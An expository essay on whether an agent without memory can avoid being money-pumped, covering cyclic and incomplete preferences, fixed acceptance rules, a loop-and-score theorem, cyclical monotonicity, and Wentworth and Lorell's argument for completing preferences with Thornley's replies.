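# Can an agent without memory avoid being money-pumped? Fixed trading rules and policies chosen in advance

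## Money pumps and agents without memory

A money pump is a series of trades, each acceptable to the agent, that leaves it paying for something it could have kept for free. Decision theorists use money pumps to argue about preferences. If a person's ranking of options lets a dealer take their money and give nothing in return, something seems to be wrong with the ranking. The usual protection is memory. Someone who remembers owning an item this morning, and what each swap since then has cost, can notice that they are paying to get back what they had, and stop. An agent with no record of its trades lacks that protection, but it might still be safe if it follows a fixed rule about which swaps to accept, ranks in advance the options it finds hard to compare, or settles on a complete policy before the first offer. How well any of this works depends on which pump the dealer runs and on what the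 agent can see.

### The three-item pump

An agent that prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A has cyclic preferences. Suppose such an agent starts with A and will pay $1 for any swap to an item it prefers. A dealer offers C in exchange for A and $1, and the agent accepts because it prefers C to A. The dealer then offers B for C and $1, and after that A for B and $1, and the agent accepts both offers. It now holds A again and is $3 poorer. Its preferences haven't changed, so the dealer can repeat the three trades and take another $3 each time.

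The example goes back to *Outlines of a Formal Theory of Value, I* (Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes, 1955), which credits Norman Dalkey of the Rand Corporation with inspiring it. Mr. S. can be a full professor at $5,000, an associate professor at $5,500 or an assistant professor at $6,000. He values a step up in rank more than $500, but $1,000 outweighs rank, so his preferences form a circle, and a cynical department head charges him $25 for each switch to a job he prefers. But the argument the paper spells out is that a rational choice picks an alternative to which the chooser prefers no other, and Mr. S. has no such alternative because he prefers another job to whichever one he takes.

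In *Money-Pump Arguments*, a short book that defends the standard theory of rational preference, Gustafsson (2022) argues that the agent can't escape by never paying for anything. He reasons that anyone who strictly prefers one thing to another prefers it by some margin, however thin, so the agent will pay some price for it, perhaps a cent.

Looking ahead is a better escape. The agent in the example is myopic because it judges every swap as if it were the last. In *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020) consider an agent that knows all three offers from the start. In their version only the last swap costs money, so a myopic agent would end with A-, which is A less a small payment. An agent with foresight reasons backwards from the last offer, where it would give up B for A-. Accepting the second offer therefore means ending with A-, and since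 the agent prefers C to A-, it would refuse and keep C. Accepting the first offer therefore means ending with C, which it prefers to A. So it swaps once, keeps C and pays nothing, using its knowledge of the later offers but no memory.

But the same knowledge exposes the agent to another pump. Suppose the dealer offers A- for A, then B for A, then C for A, and stops as soon as the agent accepts. The agent knows it would take C at the last offer. It prefers B to C, so it would take B at the second offer. It prefers A- to B, so it takes A- at the first, and pays for what it could have kept by refusing all three offers. A myopic agent with the same preferences does better. It refuses A- and B because it prefers A to both, and then takes C, which it prefers to A. So looking ahead does not always protect an agent with cyclic preferences, and for some sequences of offers it causes the loss.

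### Incomplete preferences

Incomplete preferences are harder to dismiss as a mistake than cyclic ones. An agent has incomplete preferences when some pair of options is incomparable, meaning that it prefers neither and may still prefer neither after one is slightly improved. Indifference is different, because any improvement breaks the tie. Someone indifferent between two ten-dollar notes will take either one if a cent is added to it. Sartre's young man is torn between caring for his mother and fighting for his country, and adding a cent, or even a hundred dollars, to one option would not settle his choice.

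A+ is a slightly better version of A, and A- is a slightly worse one. The agent prefers A+ to A and A to A-, and it finds B incomparable with all three.

In the souring pump, the agent starts with A. A dealer offers to swap it for B, and the agent may accept because it has no objection to B. The dealer then offers A- for B, and the agent may accept for the same reason. If it makes both swaps, it ends up with A- when it could have kept A. Unlike in the cyclic case, nothing forces the agent to make these swaps. It could equally well stop at B, and then the dealer has only exchanged one item for another. The souring pump is therefore an unreliable way to make money, as Gustafsson concedes, but he still counts the pair of swaps as irrational.

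His own remedy is precaution. At the first offer, accepting B can lead to nothing the agent prefers to A, and it can lead to A-, which is worse. So the agent should keep A. That takes care of the souring pump for an agent that knows A- will follow. He then builds a longer series that turns the precaution against it. The agent holds A, and the dealer offers in order: A less $1, A less $2, B, and B less $1. Any acceptance ends the dealing, and four refusals leave the agent with A. Again it reasons backwards:

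- At the last offer, A and B less $1 are incomparable, so it might take either.
- At the offer of B, refusing risks ending with B less $1 and promises nothing better than B, so it would take B.
- At the offer of A less $2, it therefore faces a choice between that and B, which are incomparable, and it might take either.
- At the first offer, refusing risks ending with A less $2 and promises nothing it prefers to A less $1, so it pays the $1.

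A much cruder agent, one that only follows the strict-improvement rule, would have kept A. The rule is to accept a swap only if the agent strictly prefers the offered item to the one it holds, and none of the four offers meets that condition.

The sweetening pump shows a problem with an agent that accepts only strict improvements. The philosopher Elliott Thornley describes it with pizzas in the comments on *Why Not Subagents*, a post on the web forum LessWrong. The agent holds mushroom (A) and prefers pepperoni (A+), but it can get pepperoni only by first accepting anchovy (B), which it finds incomparable with both. It therefore refuses the anchovy and keeps the mushroom. It pays nothing and ends up no worse off, but it misses out on the pepperoni.

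Economists call the habit of keeping what one has status quo maintenance. The common explanation is that people's preferences change with what they own. Mandler (2004), in *Status quo maintenance reconsidered*, objects that this treats one person with two different holdings as two different agents, so nobody can judge whether a decision made that person better or worse off. He considers an alternative explanation in which preferences stay fixed. The money pumps discussed here also require fixed preferences, because the agent must still prefer A to A- while it holds B.

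### What a stateless agent sees

An agent with no memory of its past trades can still know a lot, and how much it knows affects which money pumps work on it.

In the most limited case, the agent sees only the current offer, such as "B, for whatever you have and $1". Such an agent can be money-pumped if it ever pays, because if it will accept A for $1, it will do so again while already holding A. The dealer needs only one item, and the agent's preferences need not be cyclic.

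More commonly, the agent sees what it currently holds as well as the dealer's offer and its price, but has no record of earlier offers or trades. From here on, "stateless agent" means an agent of this kind unless stated otherwise. A program that a server starts afresh for each request is stateless in this sense if the request contains the current holding and the proposed swap, and the program returns yes or no. So is an agent whose operator wipes its memory between sessions, if each session covers a single offer and the agent can look up what it owns.

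The agent's current holding is ambiguous evidence about its past trades. Suppose the agent holds B and a dealer offers A-. The agent may have traded A for B a minute ago, in which case accepting would complete the souring pump. Or it may have owned B all along, in which case accepting would be a harmless exchange of one incomparable thing for another. The agent sees the same facts in both cases, so any fixed rule must give the same answer in both. Seeing its bank balance would not help much, because a balance of $97 is evidence of a $3 loss only if the agent knows that the balance used to be $100.

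An agent faces a matching ambiguity about the future, which memory alone would not remove. If it holds A and is offered B, it may be at the start of a souring pump or a sweetening pump. It should refuse in one case and accept in the other, so it would have to know which offers come next.

Most of the philosophical literature is about agents that know in advance what they will be offered. Gustafsson requires the agent to know the whole series of offers, because losing money to a dealer who knows more than you do isn't necessarily a sign of irrationality. This condition is sensible if the aim is to show that the agent's preferences are irrational. It also means that a dealer can take all of a stateless agent's money without showing this.

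John Wentworth, who co-wrote the LessWrong post, objected to Thornley that an agent may plan ahead perfectly well and still not know which trades it will get to make. Thornley replied that such an agent can use probabilities. Suppose the agent thinks that, if it accepts B, there is an even chance it will then be offered A+, and that it would take that offer with probability p. Accepting B is then a lottery that yields A+ with probability 0.5p and B otherwise, and the agent can compare that lottery with A. This works in principle, but the agent needs a model of the dealer. An agent with no record of past offers cannot build one from its own experience, so somebody has to supply it beforehand.

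### Decision-Tree Separability

Gustafsson's arguments rest on a principle he calls Decision-Tree Separability. A decision tree is a diagram of all the choices an agent may face and where each leads. The principle is that whether a choice is rational depends only on the parts of the tree the agent can still reach. In the souring pump, once the agent has swapped A for B, it can no longer get A. It can only keep B or take A-, and it prefers neither to the other, so taking A- is not irrational at that point. Since the earlier chance to keep A has no bearing on this choice, any mistake was in swapping A for B.

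Some readers understandably take separability for an assumption that agents have no memory. The obvious defence against the souring pump is to remember having given up A and turn down anything worse. Another is to make a plan and stick to it, which philosophers call resolute choice. If separability holds, rationality can't require either. An agent that accepts separability chooses at each point as it would if the tree had begun there, and an agent with amnesia would often do the same.

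Yet Gustafsson describes the agent in the book as acting at each step with full knowledge of its earlier choices, and when he discusses plans, he assumes that it still knows which plan it adopted and why. He claims that this knowledge gives it no reason to act. In the series of four offers, an agent that planned at the outset to keep A would have rejected the plan of ending with B less $1 because it could have had B for nothing. By the last offer, B is no longer available, so he argues that the only objection to B less $1 is gone too. Many philosophers think a plan still matters after it is made, but that dispute is about reasons. It doesn't affect the stateless agent, which could not consult the plan even if it had every reason to.

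The two also differ in practice, because memory supplies evidence as well as reasons, and a stateless agent loses that evidence. Gustafsson allows that an agent's past choices may help it predict its future ones. An agent unsure of what is coming could also learn from earlier offers how the dealer operates.

An agent without memory can still do something that separability gives it no reason to do. Suppose its designer anticipates the souring pump and builds in a rule never to swap B for A-. The agent then refuses A- when it holds B because it may have given up A, which is in a part of the tree it can no longer reach. It can follow the rule without remembering whether it ever had A. The rule goes against none of its preferences, because B and A- are incomparable. So an agent without memory need not ignore the past, as long as whoever wrote its rule took the possible pasts into account.

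### Two tests

We can compare defences by two kinds of failure. The stricter is a sure loss, where the agent ends with something worse than an option it could have kept, as in the three-item pump and the souring pump. The milder is a missed sure gain, where the agent ends with one option when a strictly better one was reachable, as in the sweetening pump. Every sure loss is also a missed sure gain, because the option the agent could have kept was reachable, but an agent can miss a sure gain without losing anything. Only an observer who sees the whole series can apply either test, so the stateless agent cannot.

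Philosophers have good grounds for distinguishing between missing a gain and being exploited. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz describe an agent with cyclic preferences that refuses the first of three swaps and keeps A, although accepting all three would have brought it A+. They allow that this may be a problem for the agent, but nobody has exploited it. There are also situations in which every agent that likes money must miss a gain. Gustafsson imagines an endless series of offers, each adding to the agent's winnings, but an agent that accepts all of them has to hand everything back and pay a penalty. Wherever the agent stops, one more offer would have left it richer. Since even a blameless agent sometimes has to miss a gain, doing so cannot be a test of rationality, though missed gains can still measure how much an agent gives up by using a defence.

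Missing a gain is even less of a fault when the agent didn't know about it. Thornley compares an agent that keeps A, unaware that B would have led to A+, to a person who didn't buy a lottery ticket that happened to win. A stateless agent is normally in this position, so it is often reasonable for it to miss a gain in order to avoid a sure loss. For cyclic preferences, the milder test is useless when A, B and C are all available, because whichever one the agent ends up with, it prefers one of the others.

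## Proofs about fixed acceptance rules

A stateless agent can't tell whether a series of trades has cost it anything, but its designer can check its answers before the first offer. An acceptance rule is a fixed function that takes the current holding, the offered item and the price, and returns yes or no. Because the answer depends only on these three inputs, a list of the answers for every combination is enough to work out how a dealer could exploit the agent.

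### Loops and scores

We can draw the agent's trading rule as a graph, with a dot for every item and an arrow from x to y exactly when the agent would swap x for y at some price. The arrow's label, w(x, y), is the most the agent would pay for the swap. The label is negative if the agent wants money as well as y, so −2 means it will give up x for y only if it also receives at least $2. For simplicity, we assume that there are finitely many items and that the agent's limits don't change as its cash runs down.

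A dealer can pump such an agent if and only if some closed loop of arrows has a positive total. A positive total is sufficient because the dealer can lead the agent round the loop, charging the full amount at each step. The agent ends with its original item and less money, and because it has no record of the first lap, it will go round again.

Conversely, suppose a dealer has pumped the agent. The agent has returned to an item it held before and paid a positive net amount. No price was higher than the label on its arrow, so the labels along the route also add up to a positive number. If the route passes through an item twice, we can split it there into smaller loops. Their totals add up to the same positive number, so at least one is positive. The designer therefore only has to check loops that visit no item twice.

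Even so, a few dozen items can form far too many loops to list. A score makes the check much shorter. It is a number s(x) attached to each item x such that, for every arrow,

w(x, y) ≤ s(y) − s(x).

The agent never pays more for a swap than the resulting rise in the score. If such a score exists, the total payment around a loop can't be positive, because the rises and falls in the score cancel out.

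Conversely, a score exists whenever there is no positive loop. Let s(x) be the largest total on any path of arrows that ends at x, counting the path with no arrows, whose total is 0. A largest total exists because removing a loop from a path never lowers the path's total, so we need to compare only paths that visit no item twice. Adding the arrow from x to y to the best path to x gives a path to y with total s(x) + w(x, y). The best path to y has at least this total, so s(y) ≥ s(x) + w(x, y), which is the inequality above.

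A score also limits how much an agent can lose through trading. An agent that starts with x and ends with y has paid a net amount of at most s(y) − s(x), however many trades it made.

The agent doesn't have to pursue a high score, or know that a score exists. If it starts refusing a swap it used to accept, that deletes an arrow, which cannot create a loop. So a safe rule stays safe even when the agent refuses swaps to items with much higher scores, and an agent that refuses every swap is safe too. If nobody can pump an agent, we can infer only that some quantity limits what it pays, not that it maximises something.

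Suppose someone would pay up to $3 for a mug but, once they own it, would not sell it for less than $7. The two arrows are labeled 3 and −7, so the loop total is −4 and nobody can pump this person. Any score that puts having the mug between $3 and $7 above not having it will fit. A market maker, a trader who offers to buy and sell the same asset, is protected in the same way if its selling price is higher than its buying price. If the person would instead pay up to $7 for the mug and sell it for as little as $3, the loop total would be 4, and a dealer could repeatedly sell them the mug for $7 and buy it back for $3.

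The souring pump is also a loop. Let A- be A with a scratch, and suppose the agent would pay 10 cents to trade A- for A. It swaps A for the incomparable B, then B for A-, both at no charge. The dealer then sells it A for A- and 10 cents, so the agent holds A again but has lost 10 cents. A designer can break this loop by forbidding either of the free swaps.

### Cyclical monotonicity

Economists call the absence of positive loops cyclical monotonicity, and they look for it in records of what people buy. *Revealed preference with optimal transport* (Lanier, Polisson and Quah, 2026) gives an example with two goods. When the first good costs $1 and the second costs $2, a consumer buys one unit of the first and two of the second. When the prices are swapped, the consumer buys two units of the first and one of the second. The consumer spends $5 each time, although the other bundle would have cost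 $4.

The consumer pays $1 more for the bundle they choose than the other would have cost, which reveals an arrow of at least 1 leading to the chosen bundle. There is one such arrow in each direction, so the loop total is 2. An arbitrageur can collect the $2 by selling the consumer the bundle they want in each period and buying the other one, and ends with the same stock.

A record of purchases contains no money pump if and only if some well-behaved utility function, measured in money, makes every purchase the best available after subtracting its price. This function is the counterpart of the score. Lanier and colleagues credit the equivalence to earlier work. They add that if a consumer fails this test, the most an arbitrageur could extract equals the smallest amount of utility the consumer must have wasted, whichever well-behaved utility function we assume they have.

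### Preferences without prices

The loop theorem also covers preferences without sums of money attached. In this case, an arrow runs from x to y whenever the agent finds y at least as good as x. The arrow is labelled 1 if the agent strictly prefers y and 0 if it is indifferent. A loop then has a positive total exactly when it contains a strict preference. Preferences with no such loop are called strongly acyclic, or Suzumura consistent after the economist Kotaro Suzumura.

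By the theorem, preferences over finitely many items are strongly acyclic if and only if the items can be scored so that a strictly preferred item always scores higher and indifferent items score the same. Ranking the items by score gives a completion, a full ranking that keeps every existing preference and also ranks each incomparable pair. Suzumura proved a more general version that also covers infinite sets, as reported in Bradley (2015), *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency*. A completion still exists for infinite sets, but numerical scores may not be able to represent it.

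Strong acyclicity is a weaker requirement than transitivity. Bradley describes a teacher who has only a rough range for each student's marks in maths and English. Ann is clearly better than Bob at maths and on a par with him in English, so the teacher ranks her above him. Bob and Carol each beat the other in one subject, so the teacher ranks them equally. Ann's and Carol's ranges overlap in both subjects, and the teacher leaves them unranked. Transitivity would require the teacher to rank Ann above Carol, whereas strong acyclicity only rules out ranking Carol above or level with Ann.

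Bradley's claim that strongly acyclic preferences are not vulnerable to money pumps is too strong if it includes swaps between incomparable items, because the preferences in the souring pump are strongly acyclic and even transitive. Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* draws the missing distinction between forcing pumps, where the agent's preferences compel it to take every step towards the loss, and non-forcing pumps, where they only permit it to.

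Petersen's Proposition 1 is that no forcing pump works on an agent that has strongly acyclic preferences and knows what each option leads to, even if the agent is myopic. A dealer can compel a swap only by offering something the agent strictly prefers. A series of compelled swaps is therefore a chain of strict preferences, and if it ended in something worse than the starting item, it would close a loop that strong acyclicity forbids. The agent needs no foresight, and it needs no memory because it compares only the options in front of it. The proposition does not determine which of the permitted swaps the agent should make. Petersen accepts that the souring pump can still exploit a myopic agent because it is non-forcing.

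If the agent makes only swaps it strictly prefers, it is enough that its strict preferences never form a loop, which is a weaker condition than strong acyclicity. Manzini and Mariotti (2004), in *How vague can one be?*, use a theorem by Douglas Bridges that, for a countable set of items, strict preferences have no loops exactly when the items can be given scores that rise along every strict preference. An item may have a higher score without the agent preferring it, so they add a second quantity, vagueness. The agent prefers a to b exactly when a's score exceeds b's by more than the vagueness of the comparison. For a finite set, vagueness can be 0 for the pairs the agent can compare and 1 for the pairs it can't. An agent that trades only on such preferences will refuse some swaps that would raise its score.

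Manzini and Mariotti also give a reason to avoid cyclic preferences that doesn't involve a dealer. Suppose that whenever someone prefers a to b and c to d, they also prefer having a choice between a and c to having a choice between b and d. If their preferences were cyclic, applying this principle repeatedly would imply that they prefer having a choice among all the items in the cycle to having a choice among those same items.

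### Repairing a three-item cycle

The agent that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A has three arrows, from A to C, from C to B and from B to A, each labelled 1. The loop total is $3, so no scores fit all three arrows. Forbidding any one swap breaks the loop. For instance, if the designer forbids swapping B for A, scores of 0 for A, 1 for C and 2 for B fit the two remaining arrows.

The dealer can no longer repeat the trades, but an agent that starts with A can still pay $1 to swap it for C and another $1 to swap C for B. Since the agent prefers A to B, it has paid $2 to end up worse off. This is a sure loss even though a score exists, because B has a higher score than A. Even if the swaps were free, the agent would still end with B when it could have kept A.

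Banning a second swap, C for B, does prevent the loss. The agent can then never make two trades in a row.

| Starting item | No ban | B for A banned | B for A and C for B banned |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Loses $3 per lap | Pays $2 and ends with B, which it likes less | Pays $1 and ends with C, which it prefers |
| B | Loses $3 per lap | Keeps B | Keeps B |
| C | Loses $3 per lap | Pays $1 and ends with B, which it prefers | Keeps C |

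With two bans, the agent can improve on only one of the three possible starting items. Two bans block a smaller share of the trades in a larger circle. In a circle of n items where the agent ranks only neighbours, one ban still lets it make n − 1 swaps, paying $1 for each, and end with something it likes less than its starting item. Two bans prevent this, and the agent can still improve on n − 2 of the n items.

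### Minimum margins

Another defence allows every swap but limits what the agent will pay. *Intransitive Preferences You Can't Pump*, a short online post, describes an agent that has the same circular preferences but finds even the smallest possible payment too much. One reply is to charge it in lottery tickets, so that it pays $1 with some tiny probability. According to the post, probabilities can't be arbitrarily small either, because somebody needs a physical way to generate them. If the agent will swap but never pay, the three labels and the loop total are all 0.

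Gustafsson would say that this agent has no strict preferences, since he holds that a strict preference always comes with some margin. Even according to the post, the agent is almost indistinguishable from one that values all three items equally. Yet it would trade round the cycle for nothing as often as a dealer asked. If trading takes time or wears out the goods, and the acceptance rule ignores this, the agent still loses.

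A designer can also impose a margin on an agent that does pay, so that it accepts a price only if it is at least m dollars below the most it would otherwise have paid. This lowers the label on every arrow by m. A loop of k arrows with total T then has a total of T − km, which is no longer positive once m reaches T/k. For the three-item cycle, m has to be $1, and the agent stops paying for anything. In a larger collection of items, the margin has to be at least the highest average label of any loop. Because the margin applies to every swap, the agent also turns down fairly priced improvements that belong to no positive loop.

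A margin, like a single ban, protects the agent's money better than its holdings. The agent may still trade A for C and then C for B without charge, and end up with B instead of A.

### Accepting at random

An agent could try to frustrate the dealer by accepting each swap only with some probability q. But a stateless agent doesn't know that it has already refused an offer, so the dealer can repeat the offer until the agent accepts, which takes 1/q offers on average. A lap of the three-item cycle takes an average of 3/q offers and earns the dealer $3, so the agent loses about q dollars per offer. If q is one in a hundred, a lap takes about 300 offers and the agent loses about a cent per offer, but the dealer can keep making offers indefinitely.

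The loop theorem therefore applies to random rules if we draw an arrow for every swap the agent might accept, however rarely. Random refusal helps if making offers is expensive. A dealer who spends two cents on each offer would lose money on an agent that accepts one in a hundred. It also helps if each offer comes only once, because an agent that accepts each step of the souring pump with probability q completes both with probability q². But random refusal delays good trades as much as bad ones.

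Lanier and colleagues consider a consumer whose purchases may vary at random and an arbitrageur who knows only how often each price and each bundle comes up. In the long run, this arbitrageur can earn as much per period as one who foresees the whole sequence, so unpredictability does not protect the consumer.

### Comparing each offer with the current holding

A simpler safeguard is to require that no swap leave the agent worse off than it is now. Bossert and Suzumura (2007), in *Non-deteriorating Choice Without Full Transitivity*, study choices that must be at least as good as some reference option, but not necessarily the best available. They suggest that in a series of decisions, the reference could be whatever the chooser picked last. For a stateless agent, that is its current holding.

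The requirement is too weak on its own. In one example, the chooser swaps y for x, x for z, and z for y. Each swap is an improvement under cyclic preferences, and no acyclic preferences could account for all three. Because the reference changes with every trade, the chooser never compares the final holding with the original one. An agent that kept its first holding as the reference would avoid this, but it would have to remember that holding.

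Bossert and Suzumura compare twenty versions of the requirement, which differ in how orderly the underlying preferences must be. All twenty rule out indifference between different options, because an agent indifferent between everything could justify any choice. Only two of the versions are distinct. If acyclic preferences can account for a set of choices, so can a complete and transitive ranking. The weaker of the two versions allows any preferences, including circular ones.

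The strict-improvement rule applies the same comparison to what an agent actually prefers, and refuses incomparable items. It does not stop the three-item cycle, because every swap in that cycle is a strict improvement. But some apparent cycles may come from treating incomparable options as ranked. The philosophers Larry Temkin and Stuart Rachels claim that "better than" is not transitive, meaning that A can be better than B and B better than C without A being better than C. Handfield (2013) replies in *Rational choice and the transitivity of betterness* that some of the options may be incommensurate, and that people can reasonably keep what they have in order to avoid a bad series of choices.

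The strict-improvement rule prevents every sure loss for an agent with transitive preferences, because the agent prefers each new holding to the last and therefore to all the earlier ones. This also holds for paid swaps, as long as subtracting the same sum from two options never changes how the agent ranks them. In the souring pump, the agent refuses the first swap and keeps A.

A designer can build such an agent from two complete rankings by having it accept a swap only if both rankings favor it. Mandler suggests a shortcut in *Introduction*, the opening chapter of his 2025 book *Economics without Preferences*. For each proposed change, the agent consults only the ranking that is less favorable to it. If a mug is worth $3 on one ranking and $7 on the other, the agent will pay at most $3 to get it and will want at least $7 to give it up. No swap the agent accepts moves it down either ranking,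 so nobody can pump it, even though it has no single value for the mug.

### When keeping the status quo is safe

Mandler has argued since 2004 that sticking with the status quo can serve people's interests, and that there is no reason to expect them to stop doing so. In the 2025 book, he illustrates this with three bundles of goods, z, x and w. Bundle z has slightly more of everything than w, and the agent can't rank x against either. If the agent swapped unranked bundles freely, it could go from z to x and then to w, as in the souring pump.

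An economist who infers preferences from choices would find this agent irrational, but its apparently intransitive preferences are harmless. It keeps x when offered z and keeps z when offered x, so it seems indifferent between them. It seems indifferent between x and w for the same reason, yet it strictly prefers z to w. An agent that was actually indifferent would be willing to make the swaps that complete the loop, whereas this agent always refuses them.

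It is less clear how far this defence of the status quo extends. In the book's opening chapter, Mandler makes the broad claim that an agent that accepts every strict improvement it is offered will not end up with an option worse than one it could have reached with a different trading strategy.

If "led to" includes staying put, the sweetening pump is a counterexample, and the three bundles already contain another. An agent that starts with w and can get z only by first accepting x keeps w, although a different strategy would have brought it z. It still meets Mandler's condition, because no one ever offered it a strict improvement.

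Mandler's claim does hold if swaps are free and the dealer makes the same series of offers whatever the agent holds. Suppose the agent ended with h but had at some point been offered a strictly better item y. Because the agent trades only for strictly better items, what it held at that point was no better than h, and so was worse than y. It would therefore have accepted y and afterwards traded only for items better than y, so it could not have ended with h. In this setting the strict-improvement rule avoids missed sure gains as well as sure losses. The claim can fail when an offer depends on what the agent already holds, as the offer of z depends on holding x.

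Elsewhere in *The Rationality of Choice*, Mandler (2025) claims more cautiously that agents can shield themselves from harm by keeping the status quo unless they are offered something unambiguously superior. If harm means ending with something worse than what the agent started with, this is correct for transitive preferences, even when offers depend on the current holding. The agent with w has missed a gain but is no worse off than when it started.

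An agent can safely relax the strict-improvement rule to allow swaps between indifferent options. Mandler (2009), in *Indifference and incompleteness distinguished by rational trade*, shows that these swaps never lead to an inferior outcome, whereas swaps between unranked options can. The designer therefore needs a way to tell indifferent options from unranked ones, since an agent may show no preference in either case. Mandler (2025), in *The Myth of the Indifference Curve*, counts two options as indifferent when anything better than one is also better than the other, and anything worse than one is also worse than the other. Two identical ten-dollar notes pass this test, so the agent can exchange them freely. A and B fail it, because A- is worse than A but not worse than B.

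## Ranking incomparable options in advance

The strict-improvement rule protects a stateless agent with incomplete preferences from money pumps, but the agent misses any gain it could reach only by first trading for an incomparable item. In *Why Not Subagents*, John Wentworth and David Lorell argue that such an agent would do better to adopt a completion, which ranks its incomparable options, before trading starts. This reverses Wentworth's view from four years earlier that there was nothing wrong with an agent that wouldn't trade mushroom pizza for anchovy or anchovy for mushroom.

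### Two people and one pizza

In the post's example, John and David have to share a pizza. They value the toppings as follows:

| Topping | David | John |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese | 0 | 0 |
| Mushroom | 1 | 2 |
| Pepperoni | 2 | 3 |
| Anchovy | 3 | 1 |
| Sausage | 4 | 4 |

A few times, someone offers two people a randomly chosen pizza in exchange for whatever they have. They accept only if both prefer the new topping, so together they behave like one agent made of two subagents, each with a complete ranking and a veto. This agent prefers pepperoni to mushroom but finds anchovy incomparable with both.

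John vetoes any swap from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any swap from anchovy to pepperoni, so they never get from mushroom to pepperoni by way of anchovy, although both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. Before the first offer, they could sign a contract in which each gives up that one veto. The pair would then rank sausage first, followed by pepperoni, anchovy, mushroom and cheese.

The contract may be a bad deal for David. He loses an anchovy pizza whenever someone offers pepperoni for it, and in return mushroom pizzas are sometimes swapped for anchovy. If the first kind of swap comes up much more often than the second, he is worse off. Wentworth and Lorell therefore randomize the contract. When John and David sign, a random draw decides whether each of them gives up his veto, with the odds chosen so that they end up with anchovy exactly as often as before. As a result, they only have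 pepperoni more often and mushroom less often.

Suppose they start with cheese and receive three offers, each equally likely to be mushroom, pepperoni, anchovy or sausage. Their chances of ending with each topping, in sixty-fourths, are:

| Final topping | No contract | Both give up their vetoes | John gives up his, David gives up his with probability 2/3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 4 | 1 | 1 |
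| Pepperoni | 14 | 19 | 17 |
| Anchovy | 9 | 7 | 9 |
| Sausage | 37 | 37 | 37 |

Without a contract, each man's expected utility is 3.23. The plain contract raises John's to 3.34 but David's only to 3.25, and the randomized contract raises both to 3.28.

The result depends on which topping they start with. If they start with anchovy, they will never hold mushroom, so John has nothing to offer David in return. The plain contract would lower David's expected utility from 3.58 to 3.28, and no choice of odds would make a contract worthwhile for him.

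### From three toppings to a full ranking

Wentworth and Lorell call preferences strongly incomplete if the agent prefers A+ to A and finds some B incomparable with both. Here mushroom is A, pepperoni is A+ and anchovy is B. To improve on such preferences, the designer adds a preference for B over A with probability p, and a preference for A+ over B with probability q. The agent ends with B more often as p rises and less often as q rises.

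The designer first tries setting both p and q to 1. If the agent then ends with B more often than it originally did, the designer lowers p. Setting p to 0 would make B rarer than it was originally, so some value between 0 and 1 restores its original frequency. If the agent instead ends with B less often, the designer lowers q, which gives David's probability of 2/3. Once B is back at its original frequency, the agent ends with A+ more often and A less often, which is a strict improvement by its original preferences.

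If preferences are transitive but not strongly incomplete, any remaining gaps behave like ties. The items then fall into tiers, which can be numbered to give each item a score. This happens when David's draw lets him keep his veto. Anchovy and pepperoni are not ranked against each other, but both are above mushroom and below sausage, so they share a tier. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that preferences are stable only if a score can describe them, because an agent with any other preferences has an incentive to commit itself to a fuller ranking.

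The strict improvement requires that the agent would sometimes hold A and get the chance to swap it for B. Wentworth accepts in the comments that adding a preference about a trade gains the agent nothing if the trade has no chance of coming up. The pair that starts with anchovy is an example.

### Trading on a settled ranking

Once the agent has a full ranking, it doesn't need to remember past trades. With scores from 0 for cheese to 4 for sausage, the pair only has to compare the current pizza's score with the new one's. If the agent also never pays more for a swap than the rise in the score, nobody can money-pump it.

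How much the agent gains depends on where the ranking puts B. Suppose it always accepts a higher-ranked item and always refuses a lower-ranked one:

| Place of B in the ranking | Result of the souring pump | Result of the sweetening pump |
|---|---|---|
| Above A+ | B | B |
| Between A and A+ | B | A+ |
| Between A- and A | A | A, although A+ was reachable |
| Below A- | A | A, although A+ was reachable |

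Any of the four rankings prevents a sure loss, but an agent using either of the lower two still misses the gain in the sweetening pump. The agent gets that gain only if its ranking puts B above A. To choose a good ranking, the designer needs some idea of the order in which offers will come.

### Gaps in the argument

Wentworth and Lorell present their argument as an intuitive sketch and list several problems with it. The first is that every offer in the pizza example is to swap whatever pizza the pair holds for another one. If offers instead swap one specific topping for another, the pair can benefit from trading for a pizza they like less. When many vegetarians want to swap their sausage pizzas for mushroom, a mushroom pizza is worth having even if neither member of the pair wants to eat it. Wentworth and Lorell suggest ranking each item by what it is likely to lead to, as well as by how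 much the agent likes it.

That value can change over time. A mushroom pizza intended for a vegetarian loses value as trading time runs out, or if the agent learns that few vegetarians are coming. So the agent may need to commit to a policy that allows for new information, instead of one fixed ranking. A stateless agent could follow such a policy only if it could see a clock or somebody told it what had changed.

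John and David may also disagree about which offers are coming, and then there may be no odds that both find acceptable. Wentworth and Lorell think bets or insurance between the two might help. Moving probability from A to A+ can also affect which other items the agent reaches later. When many pairs are incomparable, the subagents have to bargain over which completion to adopt, and they may fail to agree.

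Finally, the pair looks ahead when it signs the contract but not when it trades, which Wentworth and Lorell call inconsistent myopia. They reply that this can happen when a designer, evolution or a training process shapes an agent that doesn't itself look ahead.

### Thornley's replies

Thornley's first objection is about this mismatch. If the agent can see which offers are coming, it doesn't need the contract. It will accept anchovy because it knows that pepperoni comes next, as Thornley's Caprice Rule recommends. If it can't see them, it may end up with mushroom, but it won't know that it missed anything, so it has no reason to change its preferences. Thornley thinks the argument therefore shows only that a far-sighted designer can improve a short-sighted agent, and not, as such arguments are supposed to, that a capable agent would see for itself that it should maximise utility. In *Invulnerable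 Incomplete Preferences*, Petersen also denies that incomplete preferences make agents play strictly dominated strategies, meaning strategies that are worse than another available one.

The objection has less force for a stateless agent, because a designer has to write its acceptance rule and can look ahead. The designer can have a reason to complete the agent's preferences even if the agent itself has no reason to.

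Thornley's second objection is that even the designer may gain nothing. Imagine two pumps that begin with the same choice between A and B. In the A+ pump, choosing B leads to a chance to take A+, and choosing A ends the trading. In the B+ pump, choosing A leads to a chance to take B+, and choosing B ends the trading. Each pump has probability 0.5, and the agent chooses A with probability p. It gets a dominated result, which is a missed sure gain, if it chooses A in the first pump or B in the second. The probability of this is

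0.5p + 0.5(1 − p) = 0.5.

The p cancels out, so the designer can't reduce the probability by making the agent always choose A or always choose B.

But this calculation assumes that p is the same in both pumps. It can differ, because a stateless agent can see what it holds. Suppose the agent starts the A+ pump with A and can reach A+ only through B, and starts the B+ pump with B and can reach B+ only through A. It can escape both pumps by always accepting swaps between A and B and ranking A+ and B+ above both. It then goes from A to B to A+ in the first pump and from B to A to B+ in the second, so the probability of a dominated result is 0.

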